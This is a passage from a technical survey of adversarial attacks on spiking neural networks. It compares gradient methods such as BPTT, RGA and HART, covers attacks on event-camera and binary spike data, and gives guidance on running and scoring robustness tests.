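The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For inputs up to (1 − λ)θ, the potential never reaches the threshold and the rate is zero. With λ = 0.5 and θ = 1, the rate is 0 up to an input of 0.5. It is 1/4 at 0.55, 1/3 at 0.6, 1/2 from about 0.67 to just below 1, and 1 for inputs of 1 or more. The neuron in the earlier worked example had an input of 0.6 and spiked once in three steps.

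This curve is a staircase, so its exact derivative is as useless as that of a single spike. RGA replaces it with two straight lines, whose slopes are

f′(I) = γ, if 0 ≤ I ≤ (1 − λ)θ

f′(I) = (1 − γ(1 − λ)θ) / ((β + λ − 1)θ), if (1 − λ)θ < I ≤ βθ

f′(I) = 0, otherwise

The standard settings are γ = 0.2 and β = 2. For λ = 0.5 and θ = 1, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.6. Without leak, only the second line remains, and its slope is 1/(βθ), or 0.5.

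Both parameters account for fluctuations in real inputs. A neuron whose average input is too low to cause spikes may spike when several inputs arrive together, and one whose average input exceeds θ may fail to spike at some steps. When the researchers sampled neurons from a trained VGG-11, many had inputs in regions where the constant-input curve is flat, but their rates still varied. Using the exact curve would have wrongly removed these neurons from the gradient.

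For the neuron with an input of 0.6, RGA gives the firing rate a gradient of 0.6, compared with 1.42 from BPTT. Both gradients are positive, so FGSM changes the input in the same way. The two methods can lead to different changes only when a pixel affects the loss along several paths with opposite signs, because they weight the paths differently.

RGA keeps each neuron's spike count and average input, but discards the potentials at individual steps and the order of the spikes. The forward pass still takes T steps, but the backward pass goes through each layer once instead of T times. Memory use doesn't grow with T, because the software stores one average input per neuron instead of a potential for every step.

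With direct coding, T = 8 and λ = 1, FGSM at ε = 8/255 fooled the VGG-11 on 86.3% of the 9,306 CIFAR-10 test images that the network had classified correctly when the gradient came from BPTT, and on 93.7% when it came from RGA. On a spiking ResNet-17 with λ = 0.9, the rates were 84.2% and 92.9%. According to the conference slides for *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, attacks based on BPTT may therefore give a false sense of security.

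#### Longer simulation during the attack

An attacker can also run the SNN for more time steps when computing the gradient than the target uses for classification. This time-extended attack gives a more precise estimate of each firing rate. Doubling the steps raised RGA's success on the direct-coded network from 93.7% to 94.7%, while BPTT did not benefit. On a Poisson-coded network, RGA rose from 58.0% to 60.5%, but BPTT gained almost as much there, so the benefit is not specific to rate gradients. Doubling the steps also roughly doubles the computation in the forward pass.

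### HART

The rate gradient ignores how close a neuron came to its threshold at each step. Hao, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *Threaten Spiking Neural Networks through Combining Rate and Temporal Information*, proposed a hybrid attack, HART, that keeps this information but drops the links between steps. It changes the BPTT recursion in two ways. It deletes the terms that carry an error from step t + 1 back to step t through the leak and the reset, and it averages the errors over time at every layer:

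ēˡ = (1/T) · Σₜ φ(uˡ[t]) · ∂L/∂sˡ[t]

∂L/∂sˡ⁻¹[t] = (Wˡ)ᵀ ēˡ, for every t

Here ēˡ is the average error at layer l, and φ is the triangular surrogate with width γ. (This γ is unrelated to RGA's slope.) Every time step of a layer receives the same error from the layer above, so only φ differs between steps. The software can therefore sum φ over the time steps during the forward pass and store only the total. The backward pass then multiplies by each weight matrix once, regardless of T.

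A neuron with λ = 0.9 and θ = 1 that receives an input of 0.4 at each of three steps has potentials of 0.40, 0.76 and 1.08. A second neuron that receives nothing for two steps and then 1.2 has potentials of 0, 0 and 1.2. Both neurons have an average input of 0.4 and spike once, so RGA assigns them the same slope. With γ = 1, the average of φ is 0.69 for the first neuron and 0.27 for the second, so HART gives the first 2.6 times as much weight. With γ = 2, the averages are 0.42 and 0.32, so the ratio falls to 1.3.

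The width thus controls how much the timing of the input matters. A wide surrogate treats neurons with the same average input nearly alike, as a rate gradient does. Hao and colleagues found that as γ grows, attack success typically rises to a single peak and then falls, and that the peak lies at a smaller γ for λ = 0.5 than for λ = 1. They suggest trying several evenly spaced values and keeping the best, which takes some extra work for each new target.

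### The timestep-compressed attack

Kang and colleagues also removed the links between steps, but to save time. In a preliminary experiment they computed the gradient separately at each step, without BPTT, and FGSM reached nearly the same final success rate on a VGG-11 and a ResNet-17. Their timestep-compressed attack goes further and changes the image before the network has finished its run:

1. Run the SNN for a window of w steps, often just one or two.
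2. Compute the cross-entropy from the output of that window alone.
3. Backpropagate within the window and take the sign of the input gradient.
4. Add ε times the sign to the running perturbation and clip the total to the budget.
5. Continue with the next window on the altered image, and stop once the accumulated cross-entropy passes a chosen threshold or the time steps run out.

With w = T, one round is ordinary FGSM and several rounds are a form of PGD. With smaller windows, the attack resembles PGD compressed into a single run of the network. The attack adds up signs, but it computes each new sign from the image as altered so far, so a later update can correct an earlier one. Since every update has the full size ε, a pixel's total shift, before any clipping to the valid range, is always −ε, 0 or +ε.

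The attack drops all gradient links between windows, but it can stop early on images that are easy to attack. In CIFAR-100, these images often had small objects or poor contrast.

The attacker calculates the starting potentials in advance from an artificial input for each class. Kang and colleagues optimise this input so that its potentials resemble those of real images and already push the network away from the correct class. They must also limit the potentials to a moderate range. With a limit of 0.2 to 0.5, a single one-step window fooled the VGG-11 on 87.8% of CIFAR-10 images, and a two-step window on 92.2%. Without a limit, the rates were 14.8% and 17.0%. A two-step window with HART's gradient reached 94.6%.

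The largest time saving was 56.6% in white-box attacks, using BPTT gradients on VGG-11 and CIFAR-10, and 57.1% in transfer attacks. On CIFAR-100 with VGG-11, the attack was only about as good as existing ones. The measured time excludes offline preparation. For attacks on live camera frames, Kang and colleagues set a limit of 33 milliseconds per frame, or about 30 frames per second. Someone testing a network's robustness has no such deadline and can choose the gradient that makes the attack succeed most often.

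### Success rates under FGSM and PGD

Hao and colleagues compared HART with four other gradients on the same networks. The table gives white-box attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for direct-coded VGG-11s. The undefended networks ran for T = 8 steps, with ε = 8/255 and five PGD iterations. The last column is for an adversarially trained network with λ = 0.9, attacked with ten PGD iterations.

| Gradient | λ = 0.5, FGSM | λ = 0.5, PGD | λ = 1, FGSM | λ = 1, PGD | Adversarially trained, PGD |
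|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | 60.40% | 42.13% | 71.76% | 67.94% | 20.77% |
| BPTR | 82.67% | 99.21% | 88.76% | 99.63% | 61.45% |
| BPTT | 91.71% | 99.95% | 86.28% | 99.70% | 78.55% |
| RGA | 93.63% | 99.92% | 93.74% | 99.94% | 74.42% |
| HART | 96.28% | 100.00% | 96.22% | 99.97% | 83.54% |

With FGSM, BPTT's success rate is 10 percentage points lower than HART's at λ = 1. With PGD, the four gradients below the conversion attack in the table all fool the undefended networks on more than 99% of images, and BPTT is only 0.3 points behind HART. As in the surrogate tests, PGD's later steps can make up for a poor first gradient.

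The gaps also shrink because success rates cannot exceed 100%. When the attack is harder, the choice of gradient still matters under PGD. On the adversarially trained network, HART beats BPTT by 5 points, and RGA falls behind BPTT. The order stayed the same when Hao and colleagues restarted a ten-step PGD attack five times, with success rates of 84.7% for BPTT, 81.0% for RGA and 88.1% for HART. On the undefended network with λ = 0.5, lowering the budget to 2/255 gave PGD success rates of 66.3% for BPTT, 62.1% for RGA and 78.3% for HART. An evaluation that tries only one of these gradients could therefore overstate robustness, even with an iterative attack.

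The conversion attack is less effective when iterated, falling from 60.4% under FGSM to 42.1% under PGD at λ = 0.5. It is in effect a transfer attack from a conventional ReLU network with the same weights as the SNN. The extra steps probably fit the perturbation to errors specific to the ReLU network. Iterative examples similarly transferred less well than one-step examples on ImageNet.

The ranking is less certain for Poisson coding. In *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, RGA beat BPTT under FGSM by 58.0% to 55.0% on a 16-step network without leak. Hao and colleagues tested the same architecture, also with 16 steps and no leak, and found 75.7% for RGA, 77.1% for BPTT and 79.1% for HART. With λ = 0.5, RGA fell to 64.8%, 7 points below BPTT. The two papers' results differ by about 20 points overall, so the networks or attacks must have differed in some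 other way.

### Why a cruder gradient can attack better

BPTT follows every path through time, but its gradient is exact only for an imaginary network in which each spike has the derivative that the surrogate assigns to it. Along a long path, the errors of many surrogates multiply. Removing the links between time steps loses real information, but it also removes these errors.

The effect of the leak fits this explanation. At λ = 0.5, less than 1% of the charge from the first step remains at the eighth, even without a reset, so BPTT's links across time are weak. At λ = 0.9 about 48% remains, and at λ = 1 all of it does. As λ rises across these values, BPTT's success under FGSM falls from 91.7% to 89.9% to 86.3%, while RGA's stays between 93.6% and 94.4%.

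Part of BPTT's disadvantage, though, comes from the surrogate's width rather than the handling of time. HART's width is tuned to the target, while the standard BPTT attack reuses the training surrogate. When Hao and colleagues tuned the width for BPTT, its success at λ = 1 rose from 86.3% to 90.4%, closing more than half of the gap to RGA. At λ = 0.5, tuning added only 0.3 points. HART remained about 4 to 6 points ahead of tuned BPTT, which is better evidence for cutting the links than the untuned comparison.

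Which gradient works better also depends on the step size. FGSM moves each pixel by the full ε, so it needs a gradient that describes how the loss changes over that whole distance. At λ = 1, RGA was 2 points worse than BPTT at ε = 2/255, but 3 points better at 4/255 and 7 points better at 8/255. A smooth rate curve may not show which neurons are about to switch, but it may still be better at predicting what happens once many of them have switched.

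Simplifying the gradient helps only while it still describes the spiking network. In addition to HART, Hao and colleagues built a pure rate gradient. Within each layer, it gives every neuron with positive average input the same slope, the layer's average ratio of firing rate to input. This is hardly more detailed than a ReLU, yet it succeeded on 88.3% of images at λ = 0.5, compared with 60.4% for the conversion attack. The slopes are measured on the running SNN, so they reflect each layer's thresholds and leak, while a ReLU has a slope of 1 for every positive input.

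### How much timing information remains

Hao and colleagues dispute the claim that these networks carry very little information in the timing of their spikes. They start from the relation between a layer's firing rate and its average input. With a soft reset, θ = 1 and a starting potential of zero, it is

rˡ = Wˡrˡ⁻¹ − (v[T] + (1 − λ) · (v[1] + … + v[T−1])) / T

where v[t] is the potential after any reset at step t. A conventional network has nothing like the last term. Without leak the term reduces to v[T]/T, which usually shrinks as T grows. With leak it can persist however long the network runs. Hao and colleagues treat it as the network's timing information because it depends on when the input spikes arrive.

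They illustrate this with two input neurons, weighted 1.5 and −0.5, that each spike at half of the time steps. The receiving neuron has no leak, and its average input is 0.5 in every case. Working through six steps gives these potentials before reset, with spikes in bold.

| Order of the inputs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | **1.5** | 0 | **1.5** | 0 | **1.5** | 0 | 1/2 |
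| Positive first | **1.5** | **2.0** | **2.5** | **1.0** | −0.5 | −1.0 | 2/3 |
| Negative first | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0 | **1.5** | **2.0** | 1/3 |

The firing rate doubles between the last row and the middle one because the input spikes arrive in a different order. RGA would assign the neuron the same slope in all three cases.

To measure this effect across a network, Hao and colleagues group neurons by average input and calculate how much the ratio of firing rate to input varies within each group. Under simplifying assumptions, they find that this variation is proportional to

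((T − 1)(1 − λ)² + 1) / T²

For T = 8, the expression is 2.75 times as large at λ = 0.5 as at λ = 1. It falls as the number of time steps grows. The formula is only a rough guide, because its derivation adds the variances of different steps as if the potentials were independent, and one of the integrals diverges at zero input unless a constant in the model is zero.

Their experiments support this. At T = 8, the pure rate gradient fooled the network with λ = 1 on 92.6% of images and the network with λ = 0.5, which has more leak, on 88.3%. HART, which also uses the potentials at individual steps, reached about 96% on both. The network with more leak was therefore no harder to fool, and the rate gradient was missing something useful. This may have been timing information, although HART's tuned width may account for some of the difference.

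The shuffling results do not match this ranking. Among the directly trained networks, the one with λ = 0.5 lost the least accuracy when its spikes were shuffled, 0.25 points, although the formula implies that it holds the most timing information. Shuffling shows that the predicted class rarely depends on spike order, probably because changes in individual neurons' rates largely cancel across a layer. An attacker, however, needs to know how the loss changes with each pixel, which depends on which neurons are close to their thresholds and when. A network can therefore classify by firing rates while its potentials still contain timing information that improves an attack.

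Timing matters more in event data. The network trained on CIFAR10-DVS lost the most accuracy under shuffling, and Hao and colleagues found that BPTT beat RGA on this dataset under FGSM, 59.1% to 54.0%, at λ = 0.5. HART reached 61.1%, the better of two results, one from HART alone and one from an equal mixture of its gradient and BPTT's.

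## Attacking event-camera data and binary spikes

An event-camera recording gives the network a different frame at every time step, so the attacker does not need one perturbation that suits all of them. If x[t] is the frame at step t, the attacker can choose a separate change δ[t] for it, and the loss changes by approximately

ΔL ≈ Σₜ Σᵢ gᵢ[t] · δᵢ[t], with gᵢ[t] = ∂L/∂xᵢ[t]

Each δᵢ[t] appears in only one term, so FGSM can treat every value of every frame separately:

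x_adv[t] = x[t] + ε · sign(g[t])

The attacker takes the sign of the derivative at each time step, without first summing over time, so derivatives with opposite signs no longer cancel. In the earlier example of conflicting derivatives, this raises the predicted gain from 0.3ε to 1.5ε. BPTT still has to cover all time steps, because an event in an early frame leaves charge that affects later time steps.

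The attacker benefits from this freedom only if the gradient differs between frames. RGA and HART average over time and so produce the same input gradient for every frame, which makes FGSM shift a pixel in the same direction throughout the recording. This seems to weaken the attack only slightly. In *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, FGSM at ε = 8/255 fooled a network on 41.4% of CIFAR10-DVS recordings with BPTT, 35.3% with RGA and 42.3% with HART.

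### Integer frames and binary frames

FGSM runs almost unchanged on integer frames, which store the number of events at each pixel, but the attacker should clip only at zero. Clipping to the range from 0 to 1, as image code does, would reduce every larger count to 1.

An event camera records only whole events, but unless the researcher rescales the counts, FGSM with ε = 8/255 adds or removes about 3% of an event. The camera could not have recorded the perturbed frames, so FGSM on integer frames measures the network's sensitivity to its input rather than what someone could achieve by tampering with the camera's events.

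Repeating the FGSM step, as PGD does, helps less on event-camera data than on still images. The CIFAR10-DVS network had a clean accuracy of 78.8%, and PGD with BPTT fooled it on 45.9% of recordings at ε = 8/255, only 4.6 percentage points more than FGSM. At ε = 2/255, PGD fooled it on 9.4% of recordings and FGSM on 9.9%. This may be because the shifts are so small, since a single event is about 32 times as large as a shift of 8/255.

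Binary frames hold only 0s and 1s, so a shift of 8/255 disappears when the attacker rounds the result to a valid value. With ε = 1 the attacker can flip values, but FGSM would flip every value where the gradient sign indicates that a flip increases the loss. That is about half the recording if the gradient signs are evenly mixed.

The only possible change to a binary value x is 1 − 2x, which adds a missing spike or removes an existing one. The predicted gain from flipping it is

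gᵢ[t] · (1 − 2xᵢ[t])

The attacker has to choose a few values for which this gain is large, and so needs the size of the gradient, which FGSM discards.

### Converting gradients into spikes

*Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient* solves this with an iterative attack of up to 25 rounds. In each round, a gradient-to-spike converter processes the input gradient in three steps:

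1. Scale the absolute gradient entries to the range from 0 to 1, and keep each entry with a probability equal to its scaled size.
2. Replace each remaining entry with its sign, +1 or −1.
3. Discard any change that would produce a value other than 0 or 1.

Suppose four input values have the gradients below, the attacker divides each gradient by the largest, and the random draw keeps all four.

| Input | Gradient | Chance of keeping it | Sign | New input |
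|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.8 | 100% | +1 | 1 (spike added) |
| 1 | +0.6 | 75% | +1 | 1 (2 is not allowed) |
| 1 | −0.4 | 50% | −1 | 0 (spike removed) |
| 0 | −0.2 | 25% | −1 | 0 (−1 is not allowed) |

On N-MNIST, a set of event-camera recordings of MNIST digits, the random selection removed more than 96% of the nonzero gradient entries. It made the perturbations smaller on every dataset and made targeted attacks succeed more often on most of them.

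The converter cannot use a gradient that is zero everywhere. The attack used a rectangular surrogate, and many inputs had such a gradient in the first round. The table shows how many of the 500 test inputs per dataset had this problem, for networks trained with each of two losses. One of them, mean squared error, penalises the squared difference between the output firing rates and their desired values.

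| Dataset | Mean squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 130 | 256 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 41 | 32 |
| MNIST, Poisson-coded | 436 | 471 |
| CIFAR-10, Poisson-coded | 103 | 105 |

FGSM with this surrogate would return all of these inputs unchanged, including 87% of the MNIST images in the first column. The attack instead uses a restricted spike flipper, which flips each input value with probability γ. The random flips are meant to make the gradient nonzero so that the attack can use the converter in the next round.

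A small γ may not move the input out of the region where there are no gradients, while a large one changes the input more than necessary. The paper recommends γ = 0.05. Its N-MNIST inputs have 34,680 values, so each use of the flipper changes about 1,700 of them.

### The training loss and the next-to-last layer

With the converter and the flipper, the attack achieved the following success rates on images and recordings that the network had classified correctly.

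| Dataset | Untargeted, squared error | Untargeted, cross-entropy | Targeted, squared error | Targeted, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.31% | 93.16% | 55.33% | 47.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.68% | 98.48% | 99.72% | 40.51% |
| N-MNIST | 97.38% | 90.12% | 99.44% | 16.78% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 100% | 100% | 86.35% | 82.95% |

The training loss made little difference to most untargeted attacks, but targeted attacks on N-MNIST and CIFAR-10 did far worse against networks trained with cross-entropy. These networks seemed to have a "trap" region in which the outputs stopped responding, no matter how often the flipper changed the input. During an attack on N-MNIST, the number of spikes in the next-to-last layer rose and then stayed constant in the network trained with cross-entropy, but fell steadily in the one trained with squared error. The paper's hypothesis is that the additional spikes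 push the decision boundaries further apart.

The attacker can avoid the trap by raising the firing threshold of the next-to-last layer above its original 0.3 while generating the adversarial example, so that the layer produces fewer spikes. The attacker then tests the example on the original network, whose threshold and accuracy are unchanged. Raising the threshold increased untargeted success to almost 100% on all four datasets, and targeted success to almost 100% on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

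The 40.51% success rate for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 was therefore low because the search was poor, not because adversarial examples were lacking. On the two event datasets, the targeted success rate rose as the threshold increased, then fell, probably because too few spikes reached the output layer. The threshold tests did not strictly limit the size of the perturbation. With a strict limit, most success rates stayed high, but the targeted rate on N-MNIST fell.

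### The sparse dynamic attack

The converter chooses positions at random in proportion to their gradients, which can change more values than necessary. The sparse dynamic attack in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* checks each candidate by actually flipping it. Its loss is the margin between the score of the correct class and the highest other score. The attack succeeds once the margin reaches zero, and each round works as follows:

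1. Compute the input gradient of the margin with BPTT and the potential-dependent surrogate.
2. Find the unchanged values for which a flip should lower the margin, and keep the k with the largest gradients. The number k starts at 10 and grows by 10 each round.
3. Flip each of these values on its own, run the network, and record how much the margin really changes.
4. Apply all the flips that lowered the margin, and start another round if the network still outputs the correct class.

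The third step is needed because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, while a flip changes the input by a full 1. This step also takes a lot of computation, since twenty rounds can require 2,100 trial runs of the network, although the attacker can do many of them in parallel.

Once the attack succeeds, it removes unnecessary flips. It sorts the flips by measured effect and uses binary search to find how many of the weakest it can undo before the attack fails. This search assumes that once the attack fails, undoing more flips never makes it succeed again, which need not hold when flips interact. The final recording still fools the network but may not have the fewest possible changes.

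The researchers compared the attack with the gradient-to-spike method and with SpikeFool, an earlier attack that computes a sparse continuous perturbation and rounds it to binary values. They tested 100 correctly classified recordings per dataset, each divided into ten binary frames. The table's column with a limit shows the best result from four kinds of gradient.

| Dataset | Attack | Success with fewer than 800 changes | Success without this limit | Median number of changes |
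|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | Gradient-to-spike | 34% | 91% | 1,162 |
| N-MNIST | SpikeFool | 93% | 97% | 356 |
| N-MNIST | Sparse dynamic | 99% | 100% | 171 |
| DVS Gesture | Gradient-to-spike | 2% | 100% | 7,586.5 |
| DVS Gesture | SpikeFool | 16% | 69% | 1,908 |
| DVS Gesture | Sparse dynamic | 52% | 100% | 769.5 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | Gradient-to-spike | 4% | 100% | 2,191 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | SpikeFool | 70% | 100% | 491 |
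| CIFAR10-DVS | Sparse dynamic | 82% | 100% | 303 |

The paper's main result is an attack success rate of 82% on CIFAR10-DVS after changing 0.24% of the pixels. A recording has 2 × 128 × 128 × 10 = 327,680 values, so 0.24% corresponds to the upper limit of 800 changes, not the average number of changes made. With a limit of 200 changes, the success rate was 38%.

The gradient-to-spike method's median of 1,162 on N-MNIST is close to 5% of the 23,120 values in each recording. Applying the flipper once at the recommended γ would change about that many values, so random flips may account for most of the total.

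Ranking the values by gradient accounted for most of the attack's success on CIFAR10-DVS. By itself, it succeeded on 69% of recordings with fewer than 800 changes. Adding the margin loss raised this to 72%, the trial flips to 75%, the removal of unnecessary flips to 78% and the potential-dependent surrogate to 82%. Each gain is only three or four recordings out of 100, so the fall in the median number of changes, from 450 to 303, is clearer evidence that the additions help.

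### Attacks on raw events

Dividing a recording into ten frames discards most of the camera's timing information. *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2025) instead attacks spikes in intervals of 1 millisecond. The attack gives every possible spike position an adjustable number and converts it into a probability of flipping. The forward pass flips a position if this probability exceeds 0.5, and the backward pass ignores the cutoff, as a straight-through estimator does. The loss favours small changes, fewer spikes for the original class and a clear lead for the new one.

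This attack fooled the network on every correctly classified recording of N-MNIST, DVS Gesture and Spiking Heidelberg Digits, a dataset of spoken digits. On average, it changed 0.0305% of all spike positions in 114 iterations on N-MNIST, 0.0018% in 74 iterations on DVS Gesture, and 0.0585% in 1,008 iterations on the spoken digits.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos conclude that their attack outperforms earlier ones on every measure, but they took the earlier results from a study that used fewer, longer time intervals. On DVS Gesture, their attack flipped 0.0018% of 47.5 million input positions, or about 855. SpikeFool, which also had 100% success, flipped 0.0065% of 4.75 million positions, or about 309. The newer attack therefore changed a smaller percentage of the input but almost three times as many positions.

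An attacker would find it hard to compute such a perturbation for each recording while a camera is running. Raptis and Stratigopoulos therefore also built a universal pattern of spikes that the attacker can add to any recording. They summed the gradients at the first layer over the whole dataset, converted the totals into probabilities and rounded these to 0 or 1.

The universal pattern fooled the network on 87.7% of DVS Gesture recordings and 78.4% of the spoken digits. It is much larger than the individual perturbations, with about 37,500 spikes for DVS Gesture. The test recordings included those used to compute the pattern, so its success rate on new recordings could be lower.

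The delay before events reach the network can also vary, since a device can shorten it to save energy. In *Raw Event-Based Adversarial Attacks for Spiking Neural Networks with Configurable Latencies*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2025) sample delays at random while optimising the attack. They report higher success rates than existing methods across a range of delays on four event datasets.

### Moving spikes in time

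An attacker can also leave every event at its pixel and change only when it occurs. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time Is All It Takes*, move existing spikes between frames without adding or deleting any. A spike can move only into an empty frame position at the same pixel and polarity. The attacker must also respect one of three limits:

- the largest shift of any single spike, in frames
- the sum of all shifts
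- the number of spikes that move

The attack assigns a score to each possible move and converts the scores into probabilities. In the forward pass, it makes the most probable moves that the limit allows, so the network always receives a valid recording. The backward pass uses a weighted average of all possible moves, which has a gradient. Like FGSM, the attack then takes a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign, but it changes the scores instead of the input values. It runs for 20 or 40 rounds.

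The table gives success rates for a spiking VGG network on DVS Gesture with ten frames.

| Limit | Binary frames | Integer frames |
|---|---|---|
| Each spike moves by at most 1 frame | 96.4% | 65.9% |
| Total shift of at most 8,000 frames | 98.5% | 55.0% |
| At most 4,000 spikes move | 98.9% | 67.4% |

In this dataset, 4,000 moves affect 2.45% of the spikes. On integer frames, one move carries a pixel's entire count to another frame, yet the attack succeeds less often than on binary frames. Yu and colleagues suggest that networks trained on binary frames depend strongly on whether a pixel is active in a particular frame, while networks trained on counts respond more smoothly to a small shift. Filtering the events was not much of a defence, since moderate filters lowered the network's clean accuracy by tens of percentage points and barely reduced the attack's success.

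Yu and colleagues argue that the attack is realistic because real sensors have timing errors. However, if a gesture recording lasts 1.45 seconds, as in Raptis and Stratigopoulos's experiments, each of ten equal frames covers 145 milliseconds. A tiny shift can move an event near the edge of a frame into a neighboring frame, but other events have to move by much more than the microsecond resolution of an event camera.

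A fixed limit on moves is also stricter when there are more frames. With 4,000 moves on binary frames, the success rate fell from 98.9% with 10 frames to 48.0% with 20 and 13.3% with 40. More frames contain more active positions, so the same number of moves affects a smaller share of them.

Dipu, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property*, use the loss of timing information to hide an attack. They assume that the target network processes short time intervals, while a detector receives only the event counts over longer windows. Moving an event within one of these windows leaves all the counts unchanged, so the detector's input is exactly the same as before. To first order, moving an event at pixel i from step t to step t′ changes the target's loss by

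gᵢ[t′] − gᵢ[t]

The attack chooses the moves with the largest predicted gains and occasionally recomputes the gradient. These gains depend only on gradient differences between time steps, so they would all be zero with RGA or HART, which give every step the same gradient.

On DVS Gesture, the attack fooled a convolutional SNN on 81.6% of recordings and a spiking residual network on 34.1% when it could move up to 10% of the events. A second search method, based on PGD, reached 84.5% on the convolutional SNN with the same number of gradient computations, so the result does not depend on one particular search. The original method's success rate on the convolutional SNN fell to 34.7% when each event could move by only one short interval.

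A network that receives only the longer windows is immune to this attack, because its input does not change. However, the same moves became detectable with shifted, shorter or overlapping windows. When Dipu and colleagues required the attack to leave the counts of additional detectors unchanged, the attack's success rate on the convolutional SNN fell from 74.9% to 61.9% and then to 37.2%.

### Why ε has no equivalent here

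On binary frames, the maximum norm of a perturbation is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if any value flips. The attacker therefore can't change anything when ε is below 1, and can flip every value when ε = 1. Limiting the number of flips allows budgets between these extremes. If the attacker moves events in time, a limit on the shift in frames or milliseconds describes the change more directly.

No conversion between these budgets and ε is correct for every purpose. On a CIFAR10-DVS recording with 327,680 values, the absolute changes made by FGSM at ε = 8/255 sum to at most 10,280, while those made by the sparse dynamic attack with 800 flips sum to 800. But the sparse attack makes the larger change in Euclidean length, about 28 compared with about 18 for FGSM.

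Even two counts or two percentages may not measure the same thing. Moving a spike between binary frames changes two values, so 400 moves correspond to 800 flips. On N-MNIST, Raptis and Stratigopoulos changed an average of 0.0305% of the input, while the sparse dynamic attack changed about 0.9%, or 29 times as much. Both percentages correspond to roughly 210 flips, because Raptis and Stratigopoulos used inputs with 1-millisecond intervals, which have 30 times as many positions.

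The attacks also differ in how long they search. FGSM takes one step, so its result is a success rate at a fixed ε. The sparse dynamic attack can run for 500 rounds, and without a limit on flips it succeeded on every recording in the tests above. When every attack succeeds, the median number of flips is a better measure of the network's robustness than the success rate.

The type of change an attack is allowed to make can matter more than any other factor. On integer frames from CIFAR10-DVS, FGSM at ε = 8/255 made a spiking VGG network misclassify about 41% of the recordings that it had classified correctly before the attack. Yu and colleagues attacked a network with the same architecture and the same clean accuracy of 78.8%, but let each event count move by one frame. Their attack succeeded on 98% of recordings.

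## Running a robustness test and recognising a misleading result

A tester has to define the threat model before computing any gradient, because a network can look robust or defenceless depending on what the attacker may change. The threat model covers what the attacker knows, what the attacker can alter, and whether any wrong class counts as a success. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (Lin and Sengupta, 2025) defines its threat model before giving results. Its white-box attacker has no access to the original data, and its black-box attacker knows the target's architecture.

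### Fixing the conditions

The budget ε is meaningful only relative to a pixel scale. Image software often normalises its inputs by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.25, a shift of 8/255 in the original image becomes 32/255 on the normalised scale. A tester who applies 8/255 to the normalised values is using a budget of only 2/255 on the original scale, and the network will look much more robust than it is.

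An iterative attack also needs a step size and a number of steps, and attacks called "PGD" use very different settings. *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* uses five steps of 2/255, so a pixel can move at most 1.25ε at the usual budget of 8/255. *HoSNN* (2023), a paper on a defence with adaptive firing thresholds, sets the step size to 2.5ε divided by the number of steps. Lin and Sengupta take three steps of 0.07, although their CIFAR-10 budgets are only 0.031 to 0.063. If the step size and budgets use the same pixel scale, a single step exceeds the budget, and the attack can't refine the perturbation.

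The tester keeps the encoding, the number of time steps, the leak and the reset rule as they will be in use, because they are part of the network being tested. An attacker can choose any surrogate gradient, so the tester should try several shapes and widths, along with at least one gradient that handles time differently from BPTT.

### The test in order

1. Fix the threat model, ε and its pixel scale, the encoding, T, the leak, the reset rule and the surrogates to try.
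2. Measure clean accuracy under these settings.
3. Attack the test images with FGSM, then with PGD and an increasing number of steps.
4. Classify the finished images in a separate run, starting from reset membrane potentials and drawing new random spikes if the encoder is random.
5. Repeat the attack over a range of ε.
6. Repeat everything with networks trained from different random seeds.

The fourth step matters most for Poisson coding. An attacker can know how the encoder draws its random numbers but not which numbers it will draw later. A perturbation may work only on the spike trains used to create it, so the tester should encode each clean and attacked image again several times and average the results. Counting an image as fooled when the network misclassifies any one of ten encodings would inflate the attack's success rate. A network that misclassifies 5% of the encodings of an unaltered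 image has about a 40% chance of making at least one error in ten encodings.

The sweep over ε includes two checks. At ε = 0, accuracy must equal clean accuracy, apart from encoder noise. At ε = 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network then predicts the same class for every image, or the same distribution of classes if the encoder is random, so a competent attack must reduce accuracy on a balanced ten-class test set to 10% or lower.

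Repeating the training and test with different random seeds shows how much the result varies between training runs. Lin and Sengupta average over five seeds. The number of test images also limits precision. With 1,000 images and an accuracy of 13%, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about two percentage points either way.

### Scoring the attack

Suppose a network classifies 930 of 1,000 images correctly, and the attack makes it misclassify 800 of those 930, leaving 130 correct. Papers can describe this result in several ways.

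| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial accuracy | 130 / 1,000 | 13% |
| Attack success rate, initially correct images | 800 / 930 | 86% |
| Attack success rate, all images | 870 / 1,000 | 87% |
| Relative loss of accuracy | (93 − 13) / 93 | 86% |

The 87% includes the 70 images that the network misclassified before the attack. Including such images has little effect on the success rate for an accurate network, but the effect grows as accuracy falls. If the network classifies only 520 of 1,000 images correctly before the attack, and the attack makes it misclassify half of those, the success rate is 50% of the initially correct images but 74% of all images. An attack that did nothing would score 48% by the second measure.

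Lin and Sengupta use the relative loss of accuracy, which equals the success rate on initially correct images only if the initially misclassified images stay misclassified. If the tester also perturbs the 70 misclassified images and 10 of them become correct by accident, the relative loss falls to 85%, even though the attack has fooled the same number of images. It is safest to publish adversarial accuracy together with clean accuracy.

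### Why FGSM gives only an upper bound

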